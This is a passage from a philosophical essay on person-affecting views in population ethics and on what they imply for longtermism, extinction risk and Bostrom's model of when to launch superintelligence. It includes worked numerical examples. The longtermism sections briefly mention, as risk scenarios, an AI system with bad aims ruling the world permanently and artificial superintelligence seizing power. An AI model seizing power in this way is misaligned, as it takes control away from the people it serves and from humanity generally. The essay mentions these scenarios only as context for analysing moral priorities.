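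No particular people are the surplus ones. The natural way to divide the contingent people's well-being is to give each of them the average. Suppose the necessary people gain *n* in total in the larger outcome. The smaller outcome has *k* contingent people with total well-being *W*, and the larger has *m* contingent people with average well-being *a*. The score for the larger outcome is then:

*n* + (*ka* − *W*) + the lesser of 0 and (*m* − *k*)*a*

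If the score is positive, we ought to choose the larger outcome, and if it is negative, we ought to choose the smaller. If it is zero, either is permissible.

| Change | Necessary people | Equal numbers of contingent people | Surplus people | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam falls from 10 to 9, and three others at 10 replace three people at 1 | −1 | 30 − 3 = +27 | none | +26: do it |
| Adam falls from 10 to 9, and we add three people at 10 | −1 | 0 | good, so 0 | −1: do not |
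| Adam stays at 10, and we add two people at 10 and one at −1 | 0 | 0 | good on average, so 0 | 0: either |

In the first two cases Adam makes the same sacrifice and three people end up at level 10. The verdicts differ because in the first case three people would have existed anyway. In the third case the Harm Minimizing View would forbid the addition, because one person suffers a unit of harm. Under Thomas's rule, the two good lives make up for the slightly bad one.

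The rule can also favour the smaller of two populations. If we can create either one person at level 5 or three different people at level 4, we must create the one, because 4 − 5 = −1 and the two extra good lives add nothing. Yet creating either group would be permissible if the alternative were to create nobody.

On a "soft" view, good lives still cannot require us to create anyone, but they can justify making people who would exist anyway worse off. Thomas considers a case in which Adam falls from 10 to 9 and we add two people at level 9. A hard view forbids this. A typical soft view permits it, because total well-being does not fall, but also permits us to leave Adam at 10. Thomas borrows the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that only justify it.

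Thomas does not choose between hard and soft views. He reports Roberts's example of a choice between feeding a starving child and creating a happy one, where she thinks we ought to do the former. A soft view also seems to permit the Repugnant Conclusion: we could reduce many excellent lives to barely good ones if we added enough other barely good lives. But the hard rule is difficult to reconcile with its own verdict in the table's third case. If two good lives can make up for creating someone at −1, it is puzzling that they can't make up for Adam losing one unit when he would still have a good life.

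Roberts's view of a case involving risk also favours the soft side. A coin may land heads, tails or on its edge. Under one act, Eve exists only if it lands heads, at level 10. Under the other, she exists however it lands, at level 9. Roberts thinks either act is permissible, and Thomas agrees that this is plausible. The case has the same structure as the one where Adam falls from 10 to 9 and we add two people at 9, with three results of the coin in place of three people. Thomas defends general principles about risk on which we should treat the two cases alike, so it is hard to permit both acts in Eve's case while forbidding us from making Adam worse off.

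Both kinds of view can produce circles when there are more than two options. Thomas gives this example:

| Outcome | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | never exists | never exists |
| 2 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| 3 | 95 | 125 | 125 |

Under the wide, hard rule, we ought to choose 2 over 1 because Adam gains 5, and 3 over 2 because the same three people gain 30 in total. But we ought to choose 1 over 3, because Adam loses 5 in outcome 3 and the other two good lives don't count. Parfit used a similar circle to argue against the Two-Tier View. Thomas agrees that "better than" cannot be circular, but his rule concerns what we ought to choose. To decide among all three options, he adapts a method from voting theory, where majority preferences can form the same kind of circle. This produces a verdict, but whether we may choose one option over another can depend on which other options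 are available.

### Thornley's two choices

Thornley argues that no view on which we are permitted but not required to create happy people can succeed. He also argues this in a forum post, *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, written under the name EJT (2024). His argument is a dilemma in which one horn applies to narrow views and the other to wide ones.

The case against narrow views has three options: create Amy at level 1, create Bobby at level 100, or create both at level 10. If only the first two are available, a narrow view permits either. Once the third is available, it seems wrong to create only Amy at level 1, since she could have had 10 and Bobby could have had a good life too. But it also seems wrong to create both at level 10 when Bobby could have had 100. If creating only Bobby is therefore the sole permissible choice, adding an impermissible option has made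 it wrong to create only Amy. A defender of a narrow view has to accept that result or deny one of the two judgements.

Wide views avoid this problem because they already imply that creating Amy instead of Bobby is wrong. Thornley's objection to them uses Two-Shot Non-Identity, a case in which you first decide whether to create Amy at level 1 and later decide whether to create Bobby at level 100. Suppose you create Amy and then decline to create Bobby. The result is the same as if you had chosen Amy over Bobby in a single decision, which is wrong on a wide view.

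A *permissive* wide view allows the two decisions. It then matters morally whether you bring about the same result by pulling one lever or two, though the number of levers seems irrelevant. A *restrictive* wide view forbids the combination, so you must create Bobby if you have already created Amy, but not otherwise, even if the second decision comes decades later. It may also forbid someone who once declined to create a child at level 101 from creating a different child at level 100, though that child would have a wonderful life.

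Thomas's rule could support either kind of view. Applied only to the second decision, it lets you decline to create Bobby, because Amy already exists and Bobby is a surplus person with a good life. Applied to whole plans, it makes creating Amy alone worse than creating Bobby alone by 99.

One reply is that it matters whether you know about both decisions in advance. A reader of Thornley's argument imagined a man who wants one child and has two batches of sperm, one of which would produce a child blind in one eye. If he knows that both batches are available, it is wrong to use the defective one. But if he believes the other batch is lost, has the child, and then learns that the laboratory has found the lost batch, he may still stop at one child, and the outcome is only bad luck. Someone who knows about both decisions in advance can choose among four plans (neither child, Amy alone, Bobby alone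 or both), and only Amy alone is ruled out.

This deals with the objection about levers, since a plan is the same plan however many levers it takes. But Thornley pointed out in response that it does not remove the duty to create Bobby decades later. A defender could say that the wrong lies in the original plan, not in the later refusal. In that case, a woman who has Amy while intending to have Bobby, and later changes her mind, may do nothing wrong, while a woman who makes the same two decisions but never intended to have Bobby acts wrongly from the start. It is easier to believe that intentions matter than that the number of levers does, but the verdict no longer depends only on how well people fare.

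Thornley lists Parfit's 2017 paper with Hare's and Meacham's as a source of wide views, although Parfit's principle is not neutral about adding people. Two-Shot Non-Identity is much less of a problem for Parfit's principle. Under this principle, creating Bobby makes the outcome better in at least one way whether or not Amy exists, so the reason to create him doesn't depend on a decision made decades earlier.

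## What each view implies for extinction risk and the far future

### The longtermist argument

Longtermists start from the premises that a vast number of people may live in the future, that their well-being matters as much as ours, and that some of what we can do now would predictably change how the far future goes. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) conclude that in our most important decisions, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, where it does much more good than in the next hundred years or so.

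In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Greaves and MacAskill put the expected number of future beings at 10²⁴ or more. That figure relies on small chances that humanity settles space or that digital minds exist, so they also run the argument with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴, the last of which allows only for life on Earth.

The premise about predictable effects is the hardest to defend, because the effects of most acts eventually become impossible to foresee. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the world could soon enter one of several "persistent states", which would last for an extremely long time once begun. Extinction is the clearest example. Another is permanent world rule by a dictator or an AI system with bad aims. If we can make a better persistent state more likely, the expected effect doesn't fade over time.

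These examples involve two different aims: making humanity more likely to survive, and making future lives better if it does. On the total view, both matter for what they add to total wellbeing, but person-affecting views can treat them very differently.

### A thousand years and no children

Parfit's 2017 paper begins with a case in which we discover how to live for a thousand years, but by a method that leaves us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and when the last of us dies, human history ends. This outcome is worse for nobody, so the strong narrow principles imply that it is not a worse outcome and that nobody acted wrongly.

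Parfit thought this deeply mistaken. Given what our successors could achieve over the next million or billion years, he thought the end of history would probably be far worse, because our long lives would benefit us much less than humanity's survival would benefit the very many people who would follow. He added that increasing or ignoring risks to humanity's future would be similarly wrong.

Parfit gave this verdict before introducing the Wide Dual Principle, which complicates it. Suppose either 8 billion people live a thousand years each, or 10¹⁶ successors live eighty years each. The successors have a hundred thousand times as many years in total, but each gets about a twelfth as many. Survival is then better for people collectively but worse for them individually, so Parfit's verdict depends on how these are weighed, which he never specified. Because the collective gain is so much larger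 than the individual loss, most people who accept the principle would probably still choose survival.

Judging how bad an outcome would be doesn't settle every question about what we ought to do. Parfit thought we might be right to favour existing people over future people generally, as with the dying seventy-year-old, and he compared this to saving our own children instead of a larger number of strangers' children. So someone could agree that extinction would be terrible and still refuse some sacrifices to prevent it. But Parfit also thought it would be wrong for everyone to choose the thousand-year life, so the permission has limits, which he did not specify.

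### Two policies

An invented example shows how much the views differ. Each of the 8 billion people alive would lose 40 units of well-being if humanity died out soon. If humanity survives, 10¹⁶ more people will live, each with a well-being of 50. The chance of survival is 80%. Policy R raises it to 80.1%. Policy Q doesn't change that chance but raises future people's well-being to 50.5. Each policy reduces present people's total well-being by 10⁹ units, or an eighth of a unit per person, and changes which future people are born.

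R gives present people an expected benefit of 0.001 × 8 billion × 40, or 3.2 × 10⁸ units, which is about a third of what they pay. Q gives them nothing. The rest depends on how we count future people:

| View | Future gain from R | Future gain from Q | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view, Wide Total Principle | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁵ | both worth the cost |
| Thomas's wide, hard rule | 0 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | reject R, accept Q |
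| Narrow view | 0 | 0 | reject both |

Under Thomas's rule, R gets no credit for future people because its only effect on them is to add people with good lives in the one case in a thousand where it prevents extinction. The same number of people live with or without Q, but those who live with Q are better off than those who would live without it.

Q does better than R on the total view only because of the numbers chosen. If R raised the chance of survival by 0.8 percentage points instead of 0.1, its future gain would match Q's. Under Thomas's rule, the benefits to people already alive must be enough to justify R, which here would take an increase of about 0.31 percentage points. Partiality towards present people, of the kind Parfit allowed, would reverse the total view's verdict on R only if we gave their well-being more than 700,000 times as much weight as that of future people.

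The neutral wide view can require policies that the total view rejects, so it does more than drop one of the total view's aims. Suppose Q also made the future population 2% smaller. Total future well-being would then fall, since 0.98 × 50.5 is less than 50, and the total view would reject Q. Thomas's rule would still require Q, because the absence of those good lives doesn't count against it.

On a soft view, the good lives that R makes possible can justify its cost, so R is optional, while Q is still required.

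The Wide Average Principle favours survival only if future people would be better off than the average without them. Suppose present people's lives reach level 100 if humanity survives and level 60 if it does not. If we count only them and their successors, survival lowers the average from 60 to about 50, so R makes things worse even if it is free. If the levels are 80 and 40 instead, survival raises the average, and the effect on survival counts in R's favour. If the average includes everyone who has ever lived, whether survival raises it also depends on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, calls this kind of problem the Egyptology Objection.

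All this assumes that future lives would be good. If they averaged −1, R would add an expected 10¹³ such lives, and Thomas's rule would forbid R even if it were free. The Harm Minimizing View is stricter, because good lives cannot make up for bad ones. If one future person in a million were at level −50, R would do 5 × 10⁸ units of expected harm by creating such people, more than the 3.2 × 10⁸ it spares people now alive. The case for Q depends much less on this assumption, since raising someone from −50 to −49.5 is also an improvement.

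### How widely the case for better futures holds

Greaves and MacAskill accept that person-affecting views tend not to imply that extinction is very bad. They therefore use the risks from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain, to show that their argument is robust. Such a system might seize power or keep a dictator in power, and in either case a large population could exist for a very long time. Improving the lives of a large population of roughly fixed size is good on most theories. Greaves and MacAskill dismiss narrow views that cannot compare outcomes containing different people, and they expect wide views such as Meacham's to have the same implications as the total view for these catastrophes.

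This fits the verdict on Q, but Greaves and MacAskill do not estimate the two aims separately. They estimate that every $100 spent on AI safety does as much good as saving 100 lives, even with only 10¹⁴ future people, while $100 spent on antimalarial bednets saves 0.025 lives. The AI safety estimate covers all AI catastrophes at least as bad as extinction. A neutral wide view would have to leave out the future benefits of preventing catastrophes in which nobody survives. If only AI systems survive, whether the view can count those benefits depends on whether the systems have well-being that matters morally. Greaves and MacAskill find it plausible that they would.

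Briones Marrero, in *Razones personales en sentido amplio y largoplacismo* (2022), argues that wide person-affecting views are compatible with longtermism. She calls a view wide if it judges a situation by how good it is for the individuals in it and gives none of them priority. In one of her cases, a country can make its present citizens slightly less happy to improve the lives of later generations. In another, a policy benefits people now but leaves many later generations with lives not worth living. Both kinds of wide view favor the later generations in both cases, but neither case is about whether future people will exist.

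Briones Marrero describes a smaller case with the same structure as R. A happy woman can have a very happy daughter, but doing so would make her considerably less happy herself. Briones Marrero uses the case to show the appeal of narrow views, since many people would think it better not to have the child. The Wide Total Principle favours having the daughter, while Thomas's hard rule forbids it. So her conclusion holds on either kind of wide view if the aim is to improve future lives, but the case for ensuring that there are future lives needs a wide view something like Parfit's.

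Wilkinson shows that rejecting Q also has serious drawbacks. In the example, one present person and two future people each have either a great life (1) or one that is merely okay (0). Favouring the present gives levels of (1, 0, 0), and favouring the future gives (0, 1, 1), with different future people in each case. A third, hypothetical outcome has the same people as the first, at levels (1, 1, 0). It is better than the first because one person gains and nobody loses. If it doesn't matter who has which life, it is also exactly as good as the second, so favouring the future is better.

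Wilkinson reaches the same conclusion without the premise that it doesn't matter who has which life, which defenders of narrow views will reject. He assumes instead that any two outcomes with the same number of people are comparable. He also extends the result to small chances of improving the future. To reject this extension, we would have to hold, for example, that it can be right to give up arbitrarily large gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk.

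Wilkinson then considers policies that also make the future population larger. He adds the premise that if a change is an improvement, then making that change and also creating someone with an excellent life is at least as good as making no change. But every outcome he compares contains future people, so his argument doesn't show that we should pay to prevent extinction.

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, objects to a different step, adding up many small benefits. She imagines a philanthropist who can either save ten dying patients or halve a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of a hundred million people. The second option saves fifty people in expectation, but it lowers each person's risk of death by only one in two million. Anyone who denies that such tiny claims can together outweigh a claim to be saved from death should save the ten.

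Curran argues that most longtermist projects resemble the second option. She sets the non-identity problem aside, so adopting a wide view does not answer her objection. The objection does not apply to Q as described, since each future person can expect to gain 0.4 units and each present person loses only 0.125. But if Q had only one chance in a thousand of working, each future person's expected gain would fall to 0.0004 units, much less than each present person's loss, although the total expected gain would still be four thousand times the total cost.

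### Greedy neutrality

Some critics of longtermism think neutrality is enough to defeat it. The philosopher Kieran Setiya argued in 2022 that if extra lives do not in themselves make the world better, small risks of extinction no longer swamp everything else. Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, replies that neutrality has troubling implications of its own. (Steele has since written a chapter on the subject for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad.)

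Neutrality cannot mean that a world with an extra person is exactly as good as the world without her. If it did, adding someone at level 4 and adding someone at level 5 would be equally good, since each would be exactly as good as adding nobody. Steele therefore follows Broome in treating the worlds as incommensurable: neither is better, but they are not equally good either. Broome called this neutrality "greedy", because it can swallow up gains and losses to other people. Steele illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, to which names are added here:

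| World | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | never exists |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | never exists |

World 3 is better than world 2, because it has more well-being and more equality. World 2 only adds Cal to world 1, so it is not worse than world 1. World 3 is therefore not worse than world 1 either, even though Ben has one unit less. The same reasoning applies to gains. World 3 only adds Cal to world 4, so it is not better than world 4. World 2 is worse than world 3, so it can't be better than world 4 either, even though Ben is better off in world 2 and nobody is worse off.

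Broome concluded that if neutrality is right, global warming is "probably not bad, but neutral", because it will probably change the size of the population a great deal. Steele thinks neutrality need not be this greedy, provided we compare populations of the same size by their totals. But enough extra good lives could still offset any loss to present people, so that the change would not be worse overall, or any gain, so that it would not be better.

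Setiya compared world peace, the death of 99% of humanity, and extinction. Longtermists see the largest gap between 99% dying and extinction, but he thought many people would see it between peace and 99% dying. Steele agrees that neutrality removes the large gap between 99% dying and extinction. But if neutrality is true, world peace also seems incommensurable with extinction, even though peace would be an enormous gain for everyone alive and the people born later would have excellent lives. Steele finds this the most disturbing implication of neutrality.

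The argument is strong against anyone who expects present people's interests to determine what we should do if neutrality is true, but weaker as an argument that neutrality *requires* sacrifices for humanity's survival. If adopting R is merely not worse than doing nothing, we may do either, which is also what the soft view implies.

Thomas's hard rule is not greedy in this example. It requires choosing world 1 over world 3 because Ben would lose, and world 2 over world 4 because he would gain. But it requires choosing world 3 over world 2, and it permits either option when the choice is between worlds 1 and 2. These verdicts are compatible because the rule does not rank worlds by how good they are.

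### The people alive now

Extinction would kill everyone alive, so we have a reason to prevent it even if we ignore future people. Bostrom (2003) first supposed that there is almost no chance that anyone now alive will survive to benefit from the settlement of space. Each living person would then lose about forty years of life on average in a sudden extinction. On that assumption, he concluded, a utilitarian who cares only about people who exist or will exist should regard reducing the risk as very important, but not as completely dominating other causes such as fighting poverty and disease.

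How this reason compares with others depends on the risk. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $250 billion on healthcare systems would remove 1% of a 1-in-22,000 risk that a pandemic ends humanity this century. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, that would save about 3,600 lives in expectation, or $69 million per life. Spending $1 billion on AI safety would save 80,000 lives in expectation, or $12,500 per life. Bednets save a life for $4,000. The AI figure assumes a deliberately low 0.1% chance of catastrophe. With a 1% chance, the low end of the expert range they report, the cost per life falls to $1,250.

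These calculations are rough. They treat an AI catastrophe as one that kills everyone, and many people now alive will die of other causes before the century ends. The pandemic figure also leaves out the smaller outbreaks that better healthcare would prevent. An EA Forum post, *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, estimates that preventing nuclear war would cost $1,250 per life saved. In its estimate, a nuclear war would kill 5 billion people but usually not lead to an existential catastrophe. So concern for people alive now is a reason to prevent mass death, whether or not humanity would recover from it.

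Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending more on preventing catastrophes. They think democratic governments should rely on this analysis instead of the longtermist argument, which would justify imposing extreme sacrifices on the present generation.

Much longer lives would raise the stakes for people alive now. Bostrom thought it overconfident to put their chance of living that long below about 1%. He argued that if the benefits could be astronomically large, losing that chance is an even stronger reason to avoid extinction than losing the forty years. Gustafsson and Kosonen's *Prudential Longtermism* argues that person-affecting views might lead to longtermism, because there is a small chance that anti-ageing treatments or uploading (copying a mind onto a computer) will let some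 of us live into the far future. In the invented example, R would be worthwhile if each present person had 125 units at stake instead of 40. If a unit is a year of life, a 1-in-16 chance of living another 1,400 years would be enough.

But the prospect of very long lives can also justify taking risks with humanity's survival. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence, if it goes well, would give them 1,400. If it must be launched now or never, launching increases their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%. When Bostrom lets safety improve with time, some delay is often worthwhile, but usually only a few years unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly.

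Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. An ugly feature of the simple version of the model is that it treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, with the rest living for 1,400 years. In a discussion of the paper *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, someone who appears to be Bostrom writes that he would not defend the person-affecting stance as correct, though it may be one component of a more plausible view.

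The stance in Bostrom's paper is also narrower than a neutral wide view. If a failed launch would kill everyone and leave no successors, Thomas's hard rule would count only the effects on people now alive, as Bostrom does. But a failed launch might lead to a long future full of bad lives, and a delay might improve the lives that follow a successful launch. Bostrom's calculation leaves out both possibilities, and on a neutral wide view either could outweigh all the years of life that people now alive could gain.
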